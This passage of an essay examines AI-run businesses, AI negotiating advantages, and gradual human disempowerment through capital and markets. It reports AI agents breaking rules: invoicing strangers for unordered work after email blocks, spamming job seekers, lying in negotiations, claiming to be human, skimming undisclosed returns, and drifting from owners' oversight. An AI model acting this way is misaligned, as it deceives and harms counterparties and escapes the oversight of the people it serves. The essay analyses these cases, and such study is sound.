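Critch replied that owners could lose control through their own instructions. In his scenario, a board at first meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct the AI's course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even after the AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Meanwhile, firms whose only purpose is to acquire more resources tend to beat firms that also have other goals. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a textbook case of misalignment.

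Carl Shulman largely sided with Christiano. He argued that a few powerful governments could force a slowdown, and that trustworthy AI advisers would warn them if disaster were coming. Critch still estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that a race between cultures would end in human extinction this century.

Much of this disagreement is about how much a firm's growth slows when it pays its shareholders, and how much it slows when it stays answerable to them. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One grows by 20 per cent a year, and the other pays one percentage point to its owners and grows by 19. The second firm's share of their combined size takes about 260 years to fall to a tenth. If board meetings hold its growth down to 10 per cent instead, that takes 25 years. Paying shareholders slows a firm only a little, as Christiano argued, but Critch's story requires that staying answerable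 to them slow it a lot. Even if Christiano is right that both effects are small, this protects only people who own shares, and Ana may own very few.

### How AI has done at running firms

The chain assumes that AI can run a firm at least as profitably as people can. The best-documented real-world attempt is *Project Vend* (2025), in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that sets up AI-run businesses as experiments, had Anthropic's Claude model run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told the agent that it owned a vending machine, should generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

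In the second phase Anthropic used newer models and added better tools, including a customer database, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was making the agent follow a procedure of researching prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second AI, installed as chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after that, but the second AI approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled.

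People still stocked the shelves, made the deliveries and corrected the agents' bad decisions. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until a member of staff pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. The AI shopkeeper also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The agents seem more likely to have been ignorant of the law than trying to cheat, but an AI has to know the rules to keep them, and here people supplied much of that knowledge. The shop also sold to Anthropic's own employees, who are not typical customers, although many of them were trying to trick it.

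Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) recounts how the office experiment led to AI-run stores and cafés within about a year. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports favourably on a Stockholm café two weeks after the handover, which is too soon to separate the effect of good management from that of novelty.

Andon Market has run for longer. Its AI agent, Luna, got $100,000 and instructions to turn a profit. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), just over $60,000 was left after about five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI alone had cost about as much. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports a loss of $62,000 after four months, so one of the two accounts may have confused the money lost with the money left. Rent is $7,500 a month, which would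 account for nearly all of the five-month drop that etailment reports. The $20,000 in sales could hardly have covered stock and three employees as well, so the lab is probably paying some costs from outside the budget.

Luna managed the shop badly rather than ruthlessly. It charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, and it approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close for lack of staff. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna lost track of the attendance policy it had written, then later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), the lab had to prompt Luna to look for the policy, and lab staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. The lab has also stepped in several times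 over labour law, and one employee told the New York Times, "You can't have an AI boss with no humans."

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, says more ruthless models made more profit in its tests. If that holds in real shops, competition would favour them over lenient models like Luna, as long as staff and customers didn't leave.

### Simulated companies

Simulations allow repeated trials that would put a real shop out of business. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an AI agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with business clients. It has to use sales data and social media posts to infer what customers want, while competitors keep raising the standard that customers expect. Sixteen models each ran the company three times.

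| | Cash after the best run | Runs ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no AI model | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |

The other twelve models did worse than Qwen, and four of them went bankrupt in all three runs. No model beat the fixed rules, which set prices once and concentrated spending on a few groups of customers. The rules had an advantage, because Chen and colleagues searched for the best settings for them inside the same simulator. They estimate that a company could have made up to $2.2 billion, far more than the rules or any model made. No people played, so the results can't show whether a human founder would have done better.

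The cost of a run and the return across several companies matter more for market selection than the ranking does. The best Claude Fable 5 run cost $265 in model fees, about the cost of 11 hours of a US bookkeeping clerk's time. An investor who had put $1 million into each of the three GPT-5.6 Sol companies would have lost the money in two of them and still ended with $11.3 million. Unreliable AI managers can gain ground as a group if investors can afford many cheap attempts and the successes grow large enough. But the simulation leaves out legal compliance and the harm that real failures do to suppliers and employees.

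*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower job, in which one agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Four of the five agents earned less than a simple restocking rule. The ranking also changed when Shi and colleagues divided returns by the cost of running the model, which is closer to the comparison an investor would make.

### Agents that broke the rules

Some of the most striking results come from agents that didn't behave as rule-abiding AI would. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which the company gave seven models $300 each, an unlocked computer, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They made no sales. They sent 2,797 emails, and two agents invoiced strangers for a total of $12,431. A Qwen model that had been offering paid software audits billed most of that. When email providers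 blocked its messages, it sent 50 invoices for audits nobody had ordered, because the payment company would deliver them itself. A Grok model collected about 780 addresses from job seekers' posts and sent them so many offers that one recipient complained in a public thread. Bottleneck Labs halted both agents and voided the invoices.

Billing people for work they never ordered is dishonest even if nobody pays, so these runs are poor evidence about how rule-abiding AI would compete. They also don't show that breaking rules is profitable, since the agents earned nothing and spent about $2,800 on computing. The runs lasted only three days, which is very little time to build an honest business.

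### When AI agents compete only with one another

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) comes closer to testing selection. It simulates a freelance market in which agents either bid for jobs or skip a round to train. A fixed formula chooses the winners by price and reputation, giving somewhat more weight to reputation. Eight language models competed with two simple bidding rules over 100 rounds. The top two models each took about 15 per cent of the market, while the two rules took 7 and 5 per cent. The leader, GPT-OSS-120B, won 93 per cent of the jobs it bid for, at an average of 55 per cent of the advertised budget, and had almost the best reputation in the market.

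Like Ana's rival, it offered a much lower price with no visible loss of quality. But the simulation had no human workers, so it can't show how people would fare against such agents.

An AI agent can take many jobs at once. Chiu and colleagues tested a version with 100 agents that chose at random, and found that the more jobs each agent could hold, the more of the work went to those with the highest reputations. With a single type of job, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has an equal share to nearly 1 when one party has everything, was 0.70. With 64 types it fell to 0.24, because agents could build reputations in different niches. This is encouraging for a specialist like Ana, as long as an AI can't earn a reputation in her niche too.

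When the agents could see the previous round's winning prices, they undercut one another, prices kept falling, and the agents trained less. Tying their pay to the quality of the work increased training, so clients who could measure quality got better work than clients who only compared prices.

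## Measuring who gains when one side bargains far better

The bakery's $5 price for an hour of bookkeeping depends on competition from other AI-run firms. If Ana's old rival were the only firm left, it would have to bargain with the bakery's owner over the $78 gain, which is the difference between the firm's $2 cost and the $80 the owner would pay at most.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out how two people would divide the gain from a deal if they bargained equally well. Economists later added weights for cases where one bargains better than the other.

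### How weights, alternatives and patience set the price

Let *v* be the most the buyer would pay if she had no alternative, *c* the least the seller would accept, and *d* what the buyer would gain from her best alternative. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, is the seller's bargaining power. The weighted Nash formula picks the price *p* that makes

(*p* − *c*)^*w* × (*v* − *p* − *d*)^(1 − *w*)

as large as possible. The first bracket is the seller's gain from the deal and the second is what the buyer gains over her alternative. The answer is

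*p* = *c* + *w* × (*v* − *c* − *d*)

so the seller gets her lowest price plus a fraction *w* of the surplus.

Suppose the bakery's annual accounts are worth $100 to the owner and cost a firm $40 to prepare. In the last row of the table, a second firm offers her the same accounts for $80, which gives her an outside option worth $20.

| | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, no alternative | $70 | $30 | $30 |
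| Seller's weight 0.9, no alternative | $94 | $6 | $54 |
| Seller's weight 0.9, alternative worth $20 | $76 | $24 | $36 |

The owner agrees every time, because even at $94 she is $6 better off than without the accounts. The two gains always add up to $60, so a stronger bargainer takes money from the owner without making the economy less efficient.

In the bookkeeping case, a second AI-run firm would lower the owner's price far more than equal bargaining skill would. A lone AI-run firm with a bargaining weight of 0.9 would charge her $72.20 an hour, and an even split would reduce that to $41. If another AI-run firm offers the same hour for $5, her alternative is worth $75, which leaves only $3 of surplus, and the first firm would charge $4.70 even with a weight of 0.9.

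Some game theorists instead assume that an outside option matters only if it beats what the bargain would have given anyway. On that view, the $80 offer for the accounts lowers the price from $94 to $80 and no further. Either way, the owner needs to know that the offer exists.

The formula doesn't explain where the weight comes from. The economist Ariel Rubinstein gave one answer in 1982. In his model, two people take turns proposing a division, and each round of delay makes any deal worth a little less to them. If each knows how much the other loses by waiting, they agree at once, and the one who loses less gets more. When offers follow each other quickly, the seller's weight is the buyer's loss from delay divided by the sum of both losses. A seller can therefore have a weight of 0.9 without any clever talk, if the buyer loses nine times as much from delay as the seller does.

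Ana could face a much stronger bargainer when she looks for a job. If she loses 9 per cent of what the job is worth with each month of waiting, because she is living on a credit card, and the employer loses 1 per cent, the employer gets 90 per cent of the surplus from hiring her. An AI-run employer that can hold hundreds of interviews at once may well lose even less by waiting.

### Personalised pricing

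When *w* is 1, the seller charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay. Economists call this perfect price discrimination, and it depends more on good information about buyers than on bargaining skill.

Suppose a firm has three clients who value their accounts at $100, $80 and $50, and each set costs $40 to prepare. If the firm has to charge everyone the same price, it earns most by charging $80. Two clients buy, the firm makes a profit of $80, and the first client gains $20. If the firm can set a different price for each client, it charges $100, $80 and $50 and makes a profit of $110. The third client now gets her accounts, so the total gain rises from $100 to $110, but the clients' gain falls from $20 to nothing.

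Real sellers can approach this total capture only if they learn what each buyer would pay, and AI agents that shop for people may make that easier. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI buyer discusses wireless headphones with an AI seller. In the main condition, the buyer's instructions describe the customer, for example as someone who cares more about sound than price, but include no dollar amount. A third agent then reads the conversation and estimates what the customer would pay.

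Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI agents negotiate simulated deals for real electronics, vehicles and houses. They instructed the buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many disclosed it as soon as the seller asked. The seller then aimed for that figure, and some buyers paid more than the listed retail price. Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less hard, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budgets than at the lowest.

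### Unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the best test so far of agents of unequal ability trading real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in the San Francisco office let Claude agents trade their belongings. Each person had $100 to spend and talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. After that, nobody could step in.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one run counted, and it was all-Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people handed over the goods.

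The comparison between Opus and Haiku uses all 782 deals from the four runs. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect.

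People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the models, trading small things with colleagues, and at least one asked his agent not to haggle because he wanted people to think he was nice. Agents also chose whom to trade with, so part of the price gap may come from finding better opportunities. And people may have noticed losing a couple of dollars on a second-hand item without thinking it unfair. If so, we can learn little from the ratings about how they would react to losing an eighth of their salary.

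*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports a larger gap. As a buyer, OpenAI's o3 model kept 44 to 50 per cent of the surplus, whatever the item was worth to it. Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 30 per cent when it could pay the most and 17 per cent when it could pay the least.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that a weak agent cost sellers more than it cost buyers. The price reached when both sides used the strong model, DeepSeek-R1, was a fair benchmark. Sellers with weaker models received 9.5 per cent less than that on average, and 14 per cent less in the worst case, while buyers with weaker models paid only about 2 per cent more. The models are old, and the comparison uses only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. But losing 9.5 per cent of the price can wipe out a thin profit margin, and people like Ana mostly take part in the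 economy as sellers.

### When the stronger model loses

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that whoever has the strongest model does not necessarily get the best deal when the agents come from different companies. They ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew whether demand was high or low bargained with a seller who didn't, and they had to agree on a quantity and a payment.

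When each model bargained against a copy of itself, buyers got about 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the companies' flagship models bargained with each other, Qwen's kept 27 per cent as a seller and Google's kept 48 per cent. All three were top models, so nobody could have predicted these differences from their rank.

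When both models came from the same company, the stronger one did win, as it had in Anthropic's market. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave up 35 per cent of the surplus when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini gave up 52 per cent when it sold to GPT-5.2.

The biggest influence on the split was how much each side would lose with every round of delay, which Liang and Xu stated in both agents' prompts. Buyers got 71 per cent of the surplus when the seller was much less patient, meaning that delay hurt the seller much more, and 40 per cent when the buyer was much less patient. Under Rubinstein's theory, the shares would have been 91 and 13 per cent, so the results moved in the predicted direction but stayed much closer to an even split. The main factors together explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in the split, so any single deal remained hard to predict. Patience accounted for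 90 per cent of that explained variation, and model tier for 8 per cent.

A firm can set its agent's patience for free, but this may not help people who can't afford the best model. In these experiments, both agents knew the patience figures and took them as true. A real counterpart has no reason to believe a claim that Ana can wait six months, and may have good evidence that she can't. Liang and Xu didn't test undisclosed patience, and they set everyone's outside option to zero.

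### AI against human negotiators

These agents were all bargaining with other AI agents, but *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5 against students finishing a negotiation course at a leading American business school. In one exercise, the students were selling a property to GPT-5 and only the price was in dispute. Over 68 negotiations, GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the surplus on average.

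In a second exercise, the two sides negotiated a job offer with several terms, so they could make trades such as a lower salary for a better location. The students had just received extra coaching in this kind of negotiation. Their share was 53.8 per cent, but with only 40 sessions the difference from an even split was not statistically significant.

In the accounts example, a 60 per cent share moves the price about $6 from an even split, while a weight of 0.9 moves it by $24. The evidence therefore supports a moderate advantage over trained people when price is the only issue. The advantage over a typical customer today may be larger, because an ordinary person would probably do worse than these students and GPT-5 dates from August 2025.

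AI can also make the surplus bigger. When two students negotiated a similar job offer with each other, they reached 87 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain, while two copies of GPT-5 reached 96 per cent. Someone with a smaller share of a larger surplus could still come out ahead, but 9 more points of joint gain won't make up for the other side having a bargaining weight of 0.9. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes a trading game in which groups of GPT-4o agents achieved about as much as groups of people. Agents that used Bayesian methods, updating their estimates of the other players with each move, did better than both.

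People can also put AI at a disadvantage by favouring other people. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players in groups of three earned about 18 per cent less per round when the others saw them labelled as AI rather than human (£0.725 against £0.879). They joined the final agreement in 83.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 88.2 per cent for those labelled human. The gap was nearly twice as large when most of the group had human labels, and it also appeared when the AI was described as acting for a person.

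This bias helps people when they can choose their partners and know which ones are AI. It doesn't help the bakery if it has only one firm to deal with. It could also hurt Ana if she sent an AI agent to bargain for her and the other side treated it like any other AI.

### Persuasion

Bargaining power decides how a fixed surplus is divided, but a skilled negotiator can also change how much the buyer thinks the deal is worth. Suppose the firm convinces the bakery's owner that the accounts are worth $120 to her rather than $100. If the firm's bargaining weight is 0.9 and she has no alternative, the price becomes $112, more than she would have paid before the conversation. If the firm pointed out a real tax saving she had overlooked, she gains $8. If the extra value was imaginary, she loses $12 while believing she gained $8.

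In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI is in conversation. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders had cash incentives. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they also researched the issues in advance and chose which ones to argue.

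| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They wrote longer messages with more checkable claims, but their improvement was too small to be statistically significant. In a final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

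Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's persuasive advantage over coached debaters to the amount of information it can supply quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared, but it was still about twice as persuasive as ordinary people.

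These were written conversations about public policy and charity, and participants had little to lose by changing their minds. Someone spending her own money is likely to be more careful, so the results show that AI persuades better than people do, but not how much more it could charge.

### When skill becomes unfair dealing

Rule-abiding AI doesn't commit fraud, but the agents in these experiments sometimes lied. Zhu, Cui and colleagues had other language models judge the transcripts, and found lie rates from about 11 per cent for xAI's Grok 4 to about 40 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue, because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. An agent that lied more than its opponent gained about two percentage points of share for each standard deviation of difference, so an honest agent would give up a small part of its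 share.

Silence is harder to judge. In the accounts example, the firm could know that a competitor charges $80 and not mention it. If the owner never finds out, she pays $94 instead of $76, so the firm gains $18 by staying silent. The law has usually allowed this. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a merchant who had learned that the War of 1812 was over bought a lot of tobacco from a seller who hadn't heard, and the price soon jumped. The US Supreme Court held that the buyer had no duty to share the news, although he could not say or do anything to mislead. Modern consumer law is stricter. European Union law, for example, considers a trader misleading if it leaves out information that an average consumer needs, but it doesn't require a shop to advertise a competitor's lower price.

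US courts can refuse to enforce some bargains as unconscionable even when nobody lied. They usually look for both a weaker party without a meaningful choice and terms that unreasonably favour the stronger one. In *Jones v. Star Credit Corp.* (1969), a New York court applied this doctrine to a couple on welfare who had agreed to pay $900, or more than $1,200 with credit charges, for a freezer worth at most $300.

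The doctrine would hardly apply to the owner's $94 price. It is less than a fifth above the competitor's $80, she could have refused it, and no one would sue over the $14 difference. Courts also judge whether a price is excessive by comparing it with what others pay. If AI sellers negotiate every price separately, there may be no ordinary price for comparison.

AI sellers may in some ways be easier to hold to account than human ones. Some versions of the unconscionability doctrine require proof that the stronger party knew of the other's weakness and took advantage of it. A human salesman can deny this, but an AI agent may leave a complete transcript in which it works out that the buyer is desperate. In *Uber v. Heller* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada held that unequal bargaining power and a bad bargain can be enough without such knowledge. The contract in that case required a driver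 to pay about $14,500 in fees before he could begin arbitration in the Netherlands. A slightly higher price on every purchase is far less extreme, though some philosophers might still call it exploitation.

### Remedies inside the negotiation

The most direct remedy is to give the weaker side an agent as good as the stronger side's. In Anthropic's market, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides had Opus, though the two groups of deals weren't for exactly the same goods. In the accounts example, an equally good agent that brought the weight back to 0.5 would cut the price from $94 to $70.

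It is hard to tell whether two agents are equally good at bargaining. Liang and Xu's results mean that a buyer could pay for a top-ranked model and still do badly against another company's, so she would need tests of the particular pairing. The agent also needs to know what its owner wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), staff in six offices sent agents to exchange books for them after a five-minute chat. When the agents had to say which of two books their person would prefer, they were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about people, although it also found that the choice of model affected negotiations more than the instructions did. A buyer can fix the lack of information by telling her agent more, but a careless agent could then leak more.

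People may also choose weaker agents on purpose. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for AI agents to depend partly on how users weigh decision quality against saved effort. Someone buying a $20 item might sensibly accept a cheap agent that loses her $2. But over a year of purchases, she could lose a lot to merchants who can afford to use the best agent every time because they spread its cost over thousands of customers.

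Posted prices remove the need to bargain. If the accounts firm has to charge everyone the same, it can't use its skill or what it learns from a conversation to raise the price for one client. The rule would have to ban private discounts too, or the firm could post a high price and negotiate down from it. In the example with three clients, a posted price of $80 leaves the first client $20 better off, but the third goes without accounts because they are worth less than that to her. The rule also does little against a lone seller whose clients all value the accounts at $100, because the firm can post $100. Employers can post pay scales too, and collective bargaining often produces them.

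Disclosure is less expensive but usually less effective. Since 2022, EU law has required online traders to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. New York has required a similar notice since 2025. A buyer who reads the notice learns that the firm personalised her price, but not what anyone else paid. In the accounts example, learning about the $80 offer is worth $18 to the owner, while learning that her $94 price was personalised helps her only if it prompts her to shop around.

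A rule that AI negotiators must identify themselves would let people act on their preference for dealing with humans. In group bargaining, players labelled as AI got about 18 per cent less because of that preference. Regulators could also limit the length and speed of an AI's messages, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that such limits removed AI's lead over expert debaters. Ordinary customers would still face a very persuasive seller, and those who wanted long, fast answers would lose them.

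These remedies work better together. If the bakery's owner has an equal agent and also knows about the $80 offer, the formula gives a price of $60, lower than either remedy achieves alone. Ana's weak position in her job search is harder to fix because she has no other offer and her rent is due on Friday. A good agent could keep the employer from learning about the rent, but Ana would still have to pay it.

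## Checking whether owning capital and land keeps people secure

The rent would matter less if Ana owned enough to live on. Many retired people already live on rents, dividends and interest, and Barnett has argued that everyone could do the same by trading land, businesses and investments with AIs instead of labour. Guive Assadi agrees, and in *The case for AI property rights* he proposes letting AIs own property too, so that they would have something to lose if they overturned the legal system. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, so he shares Barnett's commercial interest in the outcome.

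Suppose Ana wants to replace a US bookkeeping clerk's median wage of $50,670. If her savings earn 5 per cent a year after inflation and she spends 4 per cent of them each year, she needs about $1.27 million. If automation raised the return to 30 per cent and she spent 26 per cent, she would need about $195,000. High returns could turn modest savings into a comfortable income, but only for people who have the right kind of savings. Their wealth would also have to keep up with everyone else's, food and housing would have to stay affordable, and AIs would have to keep respecting people's ownership of their savings.

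### Who owns anything now

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel look at who would gain if income came from capital instead of work. They report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Company shares, which should benefit from automation, belong mostly to the rich. The last column of the table shows the 2023 figures as if the average household held $100 of stock.

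| US households | Share of publicly traded stock | Average holding per household |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $5,400 |
| Next 9% | 39% | $433 |
| Next 40% | 6% | $15 |
| Poorer half | 1% | $2 |

Shares would have to rise 50-fold before a typical holding in the poorer half matched today's average.

Real estate makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own, usually a home or part of one. Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is almost the worst asset to hold when machines take over production, because no one needs it to make chips, robots or energy. Little of its value comes from the land. The median US house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the rest comes from the building, which wears out, and from being near other people, which may matter less when nobody commutes. They are probably right about the resale price,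 but a house also lets its owner live without paying rent, which matters a lot to someone without a wage.

Today's retirees mostly bought their assets with wages. Someone who turns 20 after wages have collapsed can't do that, and depends on what her parents own and are willing to pass on. Trammell and Patel apply the same reasoning to countries. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years because they had underused workers, whom imported machines and know-how made more productive. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 2021 that this advantage disappears if machines no longer need workers. Each country's income per person then stays roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help only a little, since natural resources earn around 5 per cent of world income and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including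 about half of South Africa's.

So the retirement comparison applies only to a minority in rich countries and to far fewer people elsewhere. Governments could widen ownership through public wealth funds, but that would be a new policy, since existing property rights don't provide it.

### Whether owners keep pace

Suppose, generously, that people own 95 per cent of the world's capital and AIs own the other 5. The law doesn't currently let AIs own anything, but a firm that pays its owners nothing and no longer answers to them would have much the same effect. Everyone earns 5 per cent a year. People spend 4 points of that, so their wealth grows by 1 per cent, while the AIs reinvest everything. The two sides own equal amounts when

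(95/5) × (1.01/1.05)^*t* = 1

so *t* = ln 19 / ln(1.05/1.01), or about 76 years. The table shows what happens under other assumptions.

| AIs' return | People's return | Points people spend | Growth of human wealth | Years until people own half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4 | 1% | 76 |
| 30% | 30% | 4 | 26% | 94 |
| 30% | 25% | 4 | 21% | 41 |
| 30% | 30% | 15 | 15% | 24 |

Higher returns slow the decline if people still spend only 4 points, because the gap between 26 and 30 per cent growth is proportionally smaller than the gap between 1 and 5. But people who earned 30 per cent would probably spend more. If they spent half, they would lose their majority in 24 years, although their wealth would have grown almost 29-fold by then. They would be relatively disempowered without being poor, at least if they owned something to begin with.

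The result depends on the AIs spending nothing. If they spent the same fraction of their wealth as people do, the human share would stay at 95 per cent for ever. Blume and Easley's investors also differed in how much of their wealth they spent, and the more patient ones ended up with nearly everything. An AI might well spend on its own goals, but nobody knows how much, and an AI-run firm under competitive pressure has reasons to spend little.

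Something similar could happen among people. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Workers can only use so many tools, so accumulating capital used to lower its return and raise wages. But if robots can use the tools, extra capital keeps its value, and nothing stops inequality from growing as Piketty described. Trammell and Patel expect wealth to concentrate among those who start out richest, save most and invest for the very long run.

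Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a milder version in which everyone gets about equally good AI investment advice, so they earn the same return and the distribution of wealth stays roughly as it was. Trammell and Patel doubt that small savers would earn equal returns, because the fastest-growing firms tend to be private and open only to large investors. Private firms held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. AI could narrow the gap by pooling small savings cheaply. If it doesn't, a five-point disadvantage in returns brings the halfway point forward from 94 years to 41, as the table shows.

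Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, lists how fast equipment wears out among the points in this debate that are easy to lose track of. This matters for anyone who hopes to live on a share of a data centre. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value each year. At that rate, $100 of chips must bring in $60 in a year to give a 30 per cent return after the loss in value, and an owner who spends all the income each year will have almost nothing left after a decade.

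#### Why today's owners may not own tomorrow's capital

These calculations treat capital as one thing that everyone can hold. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that people could lose their share of capital even if they began with all of it and saved carefully. Like Duvenaud, he points to the landed aristocrats, who declined partly because owning farmland didn't make them owners of factories and railways. Owning today's companies may likewise not give people a stake in whatever earns the most after AI. An index fund doesn't fully solve this, because it holds established firms, while much of the growth in an upheaval comes from new ones that outsiders can't easily buy into.

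Millidge also expects some value to go to the AIs because they will know more than their investors. Suppose Ana's pension fund puts $100 into a project run by an AI agent and asks for a 30 per cent return, the going rate. The agent has good reason to expect the project to earn 40 per cent. When it does, the agent pays the fund its $30 and invests the other $10 for itself, without having lied to anyone. If owners lost 1 per cent of their wealth this way in each round of investment, their share would halve after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks that incumbents have usually kept less than half of the new value, which would dilute them within a few generations.

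In a LessWrong thread on Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, one reader argued that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this average counts only families whose titles survived. Europe had perhaps three to four million nobles in the eighteenth century, out of 170 to 190 million people, and few of their descendants live on land rents.

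The comparison is weaker because the aristocrats lost their share to other people, such as mill owners. Value leaves human hands only if AIs can own what they earn or if nobody can make them give it up. One reader in the same thread argued that if AIs reliably served their owners, people would keep most of the capital even in competition with AIs that didn't. The reader compared this to an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats held some percentage of the capital and the same percentage of industrialists and workers were devoted to making them richer.

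Trammell and Patel assume that people will own AI entrepreneurs as capital and leave them to their heirs. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected, in a comment on their essay, that AIs are more likely to own the capital themselves, with the human share falling to roughly zero. They disagree about whether AIs will be property or owners, and no growth model can settle that.

Millidge expects the change to take many decades or even centuries, and thinks most people might live far better than now while it happens.

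### Whether people can still afford land, energy and food

A shrinking share of a growing economy does people no harm if the supply of what they need grows too, but it can harm them if the supply of some of those things doesn't. In a 2017 paper on AI and inequality, Korinek and Stiglitz suggested that machines that need the same scarce resources as people could compete for them as a growing population does, and push human living standards down.

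Suppose the world produces 100 units of energy a year and can't produce more. People need 20 of them to grow food, heat homes and run hospitals. AI-run firms spend a tenth of their income on energy. To get their 20 units, people have to pay the same price per unit as the firms pay for the other 80.

| People's share of total income | Part of their income they must spend on energy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% |
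| 10% | 22.5% |
| 5% | 47.5% |
| 2.4% | all of it |

Total income isn't in the table because it makes no difference. People could be a thousand times richer in cars, films and medical advice and still go short of energy if their share of income fell below about 2.4 per cent. If something is in fixed supply, people whose share of income keeps falling will eventually get less of it. If human and AI wealth earn the same return, the human share reaches 2.4 per cent after about 171 years in the 5 per cent case above, and after 54 years if people spend half of a 30 per cent return.

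Food could become expensive in the same way, through the price of land. Pasture in Montana costs around $920 an acre, so a buyer who wants a 5 per cent return needs $46 a year in rent. If an AI-run firm offers $4,600 a year to cover the acre with solar panels, a rancher has to match it or leave, and the price of beef has to cover the higher rent. This can happen even if the firm neither intends nor foresees the effect on ranchers or people who eat beef.
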